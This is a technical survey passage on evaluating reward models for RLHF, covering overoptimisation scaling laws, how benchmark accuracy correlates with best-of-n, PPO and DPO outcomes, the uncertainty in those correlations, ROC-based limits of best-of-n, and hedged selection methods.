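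The largest addition concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

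$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

One term arises because a policy that stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can shift its average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, regardless of the information used to train it. The other arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit. The KL divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because allowing less wastes information and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

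The test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The measure for each proxy was the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 per cent for one in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test could distinguish it from the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ only for the larger proxies. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels made the fits slightly worse but did not change their shape.

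Under either form, returns to data diminish steeply. Under the square-root law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41 per cent. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

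## How well accuracy has predicted results

Nobody knows in advance which errors a reward model will make, so how often accuracy misleads in practice has to be measured. Several research groups have done this by scoring a set of reward models on a test, using each one to select answers or train a policy, and calculating the correlation between the test scores and the results. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

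The reported correlations for accuracy range from 0.87 to below zero.

### Picking among sampled answers

*RewardBench 2* reports the highest figure, a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between reward models' benchmark scores and average task results under best-of-16. Malik and colleagues generated the answers with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tasks covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected one answer per prompt, and the selected answers determined the task results for that reward model. Among the benchmark's question types, scores on factual errors had the highest correlation with the average result, and mathematics scores were a good guide to results in both mathematics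 and programming.

The choice of policy probably raised the figure of 0.87. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these gave so many correct answers that choosing among 16 of them revealed little about how good the reward model was. They kept the weaker policy because its answers varied more. The figure may therefore be too high for a policy that is usually right.

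Wen and colleagues obtained a lower figure in a more artificial setting. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. They measured accuracy as the share of *RewardBench* answer pairs that the proxy ranked in the same order as the gold reward, and results by the normalised drop ratio, the share of the attainable gain that the proxy kept. For best-of-n, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75.

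They also scored the most accurate proxy by the average of one divided by its rank, so that first place counts 1, second 0.5 and third 0.33. It averaged 0.63 in best-of-n, while a proxy chosen at random from nine would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy therefore helped, but the most accurate proxy was often not the best one.

Pairs of proxy and gold reward models with similar accuracy could also behave very differently as selection became stronger. The gold reward hardly fell when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably under nearly every proxy when the gold model had been trained with 15 per cent of labels flipped.

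The weakest overall correlation between accuracy and best-of-n results concerns individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from users whose personal criteria for a good answer were known. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters found both generally accurate, relevant and helpful. The reward model being tested does not see the user's history, and it scores a point when it prefers the answer that meets the criteria.

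Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to select among 16 answers from a very small policy (0.5 billion parameters), and a larger language model graded the selected answers against the criteria. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and these grades was 0.26. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy, about 54 per cent, but its selections ranked second of the six by grade. InternLM2-20B's selections ranked last, although its accuracy was about 66 per cent.

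In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test for reward models from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, each six sessions long. They report that, in best-of-n sampling, scores on the test correlated positively with the quality of counselling dialogue.

### Training with PPO

When Wen and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the same ten reward models, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and the average for the most accurate proxy fell from 0.63 to 0.52. They trained without a KL penalty, so developers who use one might see a different correlation.

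Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and a KL penalty, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training the same starting model with DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models raised its average to 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Task average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
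| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the trained policy. The reward models' scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues also found, in 2024, that reward models with different accuracy performed similarly well in PPO.

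For the same nine models, how well benchmark scores predict results depends on how the model is used. The scores have a correlation of 0.72 with best-of-16 results and −0.26 with PPO results. Nine models are too few for precise figures, and without the lowest-scoring one the best-of-16 correlation falls to 0.35. For all 17 reward models, the correlation with PPO results is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without one model that scored 6.1 and ruined the policy trained on it.

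The levelling-off may partly come from how the experiment measured success. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from partway through training. If a policy improved and then deteriorated through overoptimisation, only the improvement counted. A developer who can test checkpoints as often as they did may also see little difference between decent reward models, but the differences could be larger without such tests.

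The reward models from a different lineage started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 8B SFT but was trained differently afterwards. They had the three highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were also the best at picking among 16 answers. In PPO, however, the reward model with the top score of 72.9 raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while the nine well-matched models raised it by about 6. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

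A mismatch in prompts did less damage. Two reward models that shared the policy's lineage but were trained on a different set of prompts than PPO used raised the average by 2.9 and 4.4 points.

It is unclear why lineage matters so much. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they started from or its close relatives. This bias could distort training, but they did not test whether it causes the drop. The spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers, which Razin and colleagues studied, may also contribute. Malik and colleagues advise using a top-ranked reward model's recipe to train a new one from one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model. But their evidence covers one policy and three mismatched reward models.

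Ma and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and PPO results, slightly higher than their figure for best-of-16. Their training runs were erratic. After training on one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy met 36 per cent of the criteria for lifestyle questions, up from 15 per cent, but 2 per cent for questions about society, down from 14 per cent. InternLM2-1.8B, whose accuracy was near chance, again came second. Much of the final ranking may reflect luck in training, because the policy was tiny, there was no KL penalty and the results were so uneven.

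### Training with DPO and asking people

None of these experiments measured which finished policy people preferred. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine popular reward models with high scores on *RewardBench* to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

For each of 8,000 prompts, the untrained policy wrote 16 answers, which each reward model ranked. The highest-ranked answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random position in the ranking, which was the same for every reward model. Frick and colleagues then trained the nine policies on these pairs with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Over six days in September 2024 they collected 12,190 votes, including votes on three untrained models for comparison.

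The table compares those votes with the reward models' accuracy on a separate set of human preferences from the same website. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means the best would win about 56 per cent of votes between them.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
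| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

The untrained policy scored 1178. Four of the nine trained policies scored lower, and only four scored clearly higher. The 95 per cent intervals for the lower four, about 10 points either way, overlap with the untrained policy's, so training may not have made them worse. But the votes do show that a popular reward model with a high benchmark score can fail to produce any visible improvement.

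Frick and colleagues report an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores. The accuracies in the table alone correlate with the Arena scores at about 0.71. In 27 of the 36 pairs of reward models, the more accurate one produced the better policy.

Much of this depends on the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracy and produced the best policies. Several of the researchers behind the experiment had also built Athene. Among the other seven reward models, the correlation is only 0.28, and the more accurate model produced the better policy in 12 of 21 pairs, not much more than the half expected by chance.

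Accuracy was still the best of the measures that Frick and colleagues tried on human preferences. Another measure compared the human ranking of 20 chatbots with a ranking based on how often the reward model preferred their answers. This measure had almost no correlation with the final results. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human ranking most closely of the nine reward models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. A reward model's mistakes on single answers can cancel out when averaged over thousands of them, but each DPO training pair depends on how the model ranks the answers to one prompt.

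Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the Arena results. Among these nine models, choosing the one with the highest score would have been worse than ignoring the benchmark.

### How much weight the correlations can bear

A correlation from nine reward models is a rough estimate, because a different nine might have given another figure. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation $r$ into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

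$$z=\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The Fisher transformation of a correlation $r$, $z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent reward models. For $r=0.77$ and $n=9$, $z$ is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ is therefore 0.22 to 1.82, or 0.22 to 0.95 as a correlation.

| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
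|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, overall | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Frick and colleagues, accuracy alone | 9 | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO, well-matched models | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Ma and colleagues, best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |

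If test scores and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the higher-scoring of two reward models gives the better result with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\arcsin(r)/\pi$. This probability, the pairwise accuracy, is 84 per cent for a correlation of 0.87 and 78 per cent for 0.77, but the interval around 0.77 corresponds to a range of 57 to 90 per cent.

The interval for 113 models is too narrow because it treats the models as independent. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models, many of which differed only in learning rate, number of passes over the data or random seed. Models this similar tend to make the same mistakes, so each adds little new evidence. If the 113 models provided only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the interval would run from 0.70 to 0.95, which still indicates a strong relationship.

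The 90 pairs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues overlap even more, since they all come from ten reward models. Treating them as 90 separate observations would greatly overstate the precision of the correlations.

Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their six reward models are too few to support that claim, because a Spearman correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test for statistical significance. They defend their rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these account only for chance in the choice of test questions, not in the choice of reward models.

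They also cite a score of 0.92 for best-of-16 on NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most weight to the top places. With six models, a benchmark that ranks the best one first and the other five in reverse order still scores 0.90. The 0.92 is therefore little evidence of agreement beyond InternLM2-7B coming first on both lists.

Another problem is that the figure of 0.77 is probably somewhat too high. Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics across 12 domains and looked for those that best matched nine outcomes. A single metric with no real connection to the outcomes would reach 0.77 by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, but the best of many such metrics would reach it more often. Nobody has yet confirmed the figure on a new set of reward models.

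### Why the results differ

The intervals show that some of the disagreement is due to chance. The experiments also differ in how they used the scores, which reward models they compared and how they evaluated the outcome.

Best-of-16 stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of at most 1.84, while PPO can produce answers unlike any in the test set. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues ran the two experiments that tested both methods on the same reward models and found clear correlations for best-of-n. Both experiments found weaker correlations for PPO.

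DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, is closer to best-of-n because the reward model ranked 16 answers from the policy before training and ranked no new ones during training. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model because it carries a greater risk of overoptimisation.

The range of reward models matters just as much. Telling a good model from a terrible one is easy, and including terrible ones raises the correlation. Suppose that results rise in a straight line with test scores, with the same scatter everywhere, and that the correlation over all reward models is $r$. Among a narrower group whose scores have $u$ times the standard deviation, the correlation is

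$$r'=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If $r$ is 0.87 and the scores on a shortlist spread a third as widely as in the full set, $r'$ is 0.51. The model with the higher score then gives the better result 67 per cent of the time, down from 84. The benchmark is as good as before, but the remaining candidates are more alike, so other influences on the result count for more. Most developers choose from a shortlist like this, because they rarely consider a reward model that they already know to be bad.

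The nine models in the human-vote experiment covered a narrow range because Frick and colleagues deliberately picked them from the top ranks of *RewardBench*. This helps to explain the benchmark's poor result, but a narrow range should only weaken a correlation, not make it negative, except by chance. Another possible reason is that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found a hint of this: scores on *RewardBench* and its successor agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for Malik and colleagues' own.

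The choice of final test can also make accuracy look more predictive. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the proxies and the gold reward came from the same language model and largely the same data, and accuracy measured agreement with that gold reward. Real reward models differ in architecture, data and purpose, and their errors are less like random label noise. Frick and colleagues took the accuracy test, most of the training prompts and the final votes from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy will probably predict results less well for a developer whose users differ from that site's visitors.

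Accuracy also depends on whether the labels mark correctness or human preference. Frick and colleagues tested their reward models on a second set of answer pairs, each with one demonstrably correct answer and one wrong one. Average accuracy on these pairs correlated at about 0.60 with the human votes, compared with 0.71 for accuracy on human preferences. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B came second of the nine on correctness and eighth on human preferences, and its policy came fourth in the votes. When the researchers adjusted the votes for the style of the answers, the correlations with accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, while those for correctness stayed the same. Accuracy on human preferences therefore partly predicts voters' taste for certain styles.

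Subject matter has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues found that, for best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with mathematics results at 0.61. Accuracy on chat, programming or safety prompts correlated with those same results at only 0.24 to 0.34. An average over all subjects can hide such differences, which is one reason to redesign the test for the intended use.

### The case for accuracy

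Measuring accuracy takes little compute. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to score a reward model with 8 billion parameters on their benchmark, whereas one PPO run took two days on 16 processors, or 768 processor-hours. A developer could score thousands of reward models with the compute used for one PPO run.

The obvious alternatives to accuracy have mostly predicted results less well. Besides the weak results for chatbot rankings, Wen and colleagues found almost no connection between expected calibration error and the results of training. The Spearman correlation was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, while accuracy measured on the same answers reached 0.66 and 0.67. Some refined measures did slightly better than accuracy, but they also checked whether the reward model ranks answers correctly.

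Errors in the final measurement also make accuracy look like a worse predictor than it is. If the Arena scores had been exact, the correlation of 0.71 would have been about 0.74. The correction is probably larger for the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, where the nine well-matched policies scored so close together that their order could be due to chance.

Accuracy is most useful for removing bad candidates. The three reward models trained on flipped labels had the lowest benchmark scores of the 17 and did worst among those that matched the policy. One lowered the task average from 54.1 to 38.0, which a test lasting a few minutes would have prevented. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is a "prerequisite" for strong RLHF training but not sufficient.

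However, the accuracy required may be quite low. In one experiment, a reward model that picked the right answer about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing, trained a policy as good as any other. Accuracy may not be needed at all on a test that doesn't suit the task. InternLM2-1.8B barely beat guessing on personal preferences, yet using it in PPO more than doubled the policy's score.

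## Choosing a reward model to pick among sampled answers

Best-of-n uses only the answer that a reward model ranks first. A perfectly accurate reward model always ranks the best sampled answer first, so no other model can beat it. Among imperfect models, the top of the ranking matters more as n grows. With n = 100, the selected answer is on average at about the 99th percentile of the scores, and pairwise accuracy gives little weight to answers in that range. Average accuracy can therefore be misleading for best-of-n, even though its correlation with best-of-16 results was 0.87 in *RewardBench 2*.

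### The limit for large n

If every answer is either right or wrong, a short formula gives the accuracy that best-of-n approaches as n grows. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are right. For any threshold on the reward model's score, let $T$ be the share of right answers above it and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it. These are the true and false positive rates. Among all answers above the threshold, the share that are right is

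$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

With more answers to choose from, the winner comes from above an ever higher threshold, where $T$ and $F$ both approach zero and only their ratio matters. If the curve of $T$ against $F$ leaves the origin with slope $s$, then $T\approx sF$ near the origin. $F$ cancels, and the accuracy of best-of-n tends to

$$\frac{ps}{ps+1-p}$$

The slope $s$ measures how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get a top score. With $p=0.3$, the limit is 79 per cent for a slope of 9 and 46 per cent for a slope of 2. AUROC does not appear in the formula, so the model with the lower limit can have the higher AUROC.

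Suppose two reward models each give only a high or a low score, with ties broken at random. The strict model gives the high score to 45 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, so its slope is 9 and its AUROC is 0.70. The lenient model gives the high score to every right answer and to half of the wrong ones, so its slope is 2 and its AUROC is 0.75. For a policy that is right 30 per cent of the time, best-of-n reaches these accuracies:

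| n | Strict model | Lenient model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 40.5% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 45.5% | 76.0% |
| 16 | 76.4% | 46.2% | 99.7% |
| Limit | 79.4% | 46.2% | 100% |

The lenient model is better only at n = 2. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove the limit and also give the accuracy at every n from 2 upwards:

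$$1-(1-p)\,n\int_0^1\left[(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F))\right]^{n-1}dF$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a random answer scores below the threshold. At n = 2 the formula reduces to $p^2+2p(1-p)\times\text{AUROC}$, so the model with the higher AUROC is always the better choice. As n grows, the power in the integral shrinks the contribution of every part of the curve except the part near the origin.

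The formula also shows when drawing more answers can lower accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls with n if the curve is concave, meaning that higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be right as lower-scoring ones. So for right-or-wrong tasks, overoptimisation in best-of-n can occur only if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right over some range of scores, as with the rare top-scoring errors described earlier.

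These results hold for one prompt at a time, so putting an average accuracy across prompts into the formula can give a badly wrong limit. If a policy is right 60 per cent of the time on half of its prompts and never on the other half, its average accuracy is also 30 per cent. But a slope of 9 then gives a limit of 47 per cent instead of 79, because no reward model can select a right answer that the policy never writes. Prompts that a policy almost never answers correctly are common. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 27 per cent accuracy on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, but almost never solved 44 of them.

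AUROC can mislead in a similar way if a tester pools answers to different prompts. A reward model may score answers to easy prompts higher, which raises the pooled AUROC but doesn't help the model choose among answers to the same prompt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 for pooled answers and 0.75 within tasks.

### Whether results at small n predict those at large n

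Accuracy with a few sampled answers does not, in general, predict accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a reward model's accuracy tends to a limit below 100 per cent as the number of answers n grows, then for any chosen n there are other reward models with almost identical results up to that n. One of these later falls to zero accuracy, while another rises to 100 per cent. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall to zero like this, but early results still give no useful upper bound on later ones. This is because accuracy at large n depends on the part of the curve near the origin, and a test with few answers reveals little about that part.

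They checked the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500. Their reward models were language models that reasoned about an answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, usually with five scores averaged. For a few questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, estimated each reward model's curve and used it to predict the best-of-n results. The predictions closely matched the actual results. On one GSM8K question, the reward models performed almost identically up to n = 3 and then diverged. The same happened across the whole GSM8K test set, where a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter reward model performed equally well at small n but noticeably differently at larger n.

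Short extrapolations can still work. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar used 2 to 6 attempts per task to predict best-of-n results for n up to 16. A simple power-law curve was off by 1.6 percentage points on average, and a detailed model of the scores was off by 3.3. These forecasts are useful, but the theorem shows that early results can't guarantee them, so an operator who plans to draw 64 answers should test with at least 64.

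Dorner and colleagues also studied rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above a threshold. If the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of answers, and the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as that number grows. Switching to rejection sampling can therefore save compute, but it doesn't change which reward model is best when the budget is large.

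### Drawing and reading a best-of-k curve

A *best-of-k curve* plots the average true value of the chosen answer against the number of answers on offer, k. To draw one, a tester samples N answers to each prompt, finds their true values and ranks them by the reward model's score. Repeatedly sampling k answers from the N would give an estimate, but an exact average is just as easy. If $v_{(i)}$ is the true value of the answer ranked $i$-th from the bottom, the average over all subsets of size k is

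$$\frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{i-1}{k-1}v_{(i)}$$

The factor $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ counts the subsets in which the answer ranked $i$-th has the highest score. The tester then averages the result over prompts.

The four answers from the first example, with true values of 10, 6, 5 and 0, give a small case. Reward model A, which swapped the top two, and reward model B, which put the worthless answer second, have these curves:

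| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 7.17 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 10.00 |

The maximum of the curve is the best result an operator can get from a reward model by choosing k. For A, it is 7.17, at k = 2. Using every answer gives the value at the end of the curve, which for A is 6.00, or 1.17 lower because k is too high. B's curve is still rising at its end, so its maximum may lie beyond the tested range.

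Real curves are noisy, especially at the right-hand end, where k equals N and each prompt contributes just one selected answer. Sampling several times as many answers as the largest k of interest reduces this noise. Noise also tends to inflate the curve's highest point. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing k on half of the prompts and measuring the result on the other half.

Comparing reward models on the same sampled answers removes some of the noise. Suppose that on 10 per cent of 500 prompts, exactly one of two models picks a right answer. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of 1 point could easily be due to chance.

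### Choosing n

Early work on this problem concerned programs and unit tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) studied systems that keep sampling until an answer passes an imperfect check, such as a test suite that some wrong programs also pass. According to Iyengar's summary of the results, these false positives limit how accurate resampling can be, and the best number of attempts is often small.

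Huang and colleagues give a bound that shows how the best n depends on the reward model. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the policy's answers is $\varepsilon$, and the coverage coefficient of the target policy is $C$. Once n is large enough for the sample to be likely to contain good answers, the shortfall of best-of-n against the target is at most a constant times

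$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

A larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's, which shrinks the first term, but it is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the second. The two terms balance when n is about $(C\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the reward model's error allows about 1.6 times as many answers before the second term exceeds the first.

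An operator cannot use this formula to calculate the best n, because the constants, the coverage and the error are unknown and differ between prompts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible in practice to know where overoptimisation begins. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the policy's coverage with the curve of true against false positive rates to describe the shortfall exactly, but an operator would still need to estimate both.

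Measuring on a labelled sample avoids the problem. Iyengar used a pilot, typically with 32 answers per task, to choose how many answers to draw, which models to draw them from, and how strictly to check them. On tasks outside the pilot, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choices in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The tests covered systems that accept or reject each answer, so they are stronger evidence for using a pilot than for any particular n in best-of-n.

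### Hedged selection

Instead of lowering n, an operator can stop giving the highest score the final word. Huang and colleagues propose a method based on pessimism, the principle of distrusting high estimates where the evidence behind them is thin. It gives an answer with score $\hat r$ the weight

$$\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and the method chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the sampled answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

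If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $1+1/\beta$. If the policy writes an overrated answer once in 1,000 times, the method with $\beta=0.1$ would choose it only about 1 per cent of the time, however large n is, compared with 63 per cent for best-of-1,000 in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed $\beta$ the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. They also prove that with the right $\beta$ the shortfall is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which is the best order any method can guarantee.

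They compared it with ordinary best-of-n at n = 8,192, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the policy. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer from the policy.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
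| ArmoRM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The pessimistic method helped most on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison favours the pessimistic method because $\beta$ was tuned for each case while n stayed fixed. The choice of reward model mattered much more than pessimism. On MATH, replacing OASST with Llama-RM raised the lift from best-of-n by 38 points, while pessimism added at most 5. ArmoRM, which led the original *RewardBench* ranking, gave only about half of Llama-RM's lift on MATH.

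Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare overoptimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. One of their remedies is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score. Setting $\lambda=0$ picks at random, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. Their HedgeTune algorithm chooses $\lambda$ or n by using a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards to find where the average true reward stops rising.

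HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, but this cannot hold for every true reward. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.61 at n = 3, about 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. An algorithm that looks for a single turning point could choose the n where the average is near its low point, and plotting the whole curve would reveal the mistake.

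In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. Soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved roughly 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and had each one score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n reached the peak and avoided the fall. The best setting was to ignore the proxy when it was always at odds with the true reward.

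Hedging thus mainly protects an operator from drawing too many answers. Tuning it requires some true rewards, and an operator who has them can also use them to find the number of answers at which best-of-n performs best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic method and reports that its accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as n increased, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

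### When best-of-n results mislead

A best-of-n test can mislead if it defines a good answer poorly. In mathematics, testers usually check only the final answer, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, from process reward models, which score each step. Checking only the final answer can penalise a process reward model for rejecting a solution that has faulty steps but the right answer.

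Suppose one reward model always selects a solution with the right final number, but a third of these solutions contain faulty reasoning. Another selects a fully sound solution 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The first scores higher on final answers, 100 per cent against 90, but the second is better if people will read and reuse the reasoning, because 90 per cent of its solutions are sound, against 67 per cent of the first's. Grading a sample of the selected solutions in full would reveal this difference. Measuring final-answer accuracy over larger numbers of sampled answers would repeat the mistake, because it relies on the same check.

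Results can also fail to transfer between subjects. Iyengar tested a score that combines many imperfect checkers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer was 86 to 93 per cent accurate on MATH-500, compared with about 81 per cent when language-model judges chose. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method was about 43 per cent accurate, less than the 46 to 49 per cent from a single call to a judge.

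Changing the policy can also change the result. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset each threshold to pass 90 per cent of the right answers, which suggests that the larger model's scores were higher overall. Such a shift doesn't affect best-of-n when all the answers come from one policy, but it can distort the choice when they come from several.

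### The order of checks

The cheap checks come first, because they reduce the number of candidates that need the expensive ones.

1. Decide which policy will write the answers, how many it can write per prompt, and what makes an answer good for the people who will use it.
2. Measure each candidate's accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in the intended subject, and drop those that are close to guessing. If the system will offer only two answers, this accuracy nearly settles the choice.
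3. Sample answers from the actual policy and score them with every remaining candidate. One set of answers serves all of them. If people must label the answers, they can start with those at the top of each ranking: with 64 answers per prompt and k of at least 8, the 20 highest-scoring ones carry at least 96 per cent of the weight in the best-of-k formula.
4. Draw the best-of-k curves and choose the reward model that does best at the planned k. If k is open, compare the maxima on prompts that played no part in choosing k, and count the cost of the extra answers.
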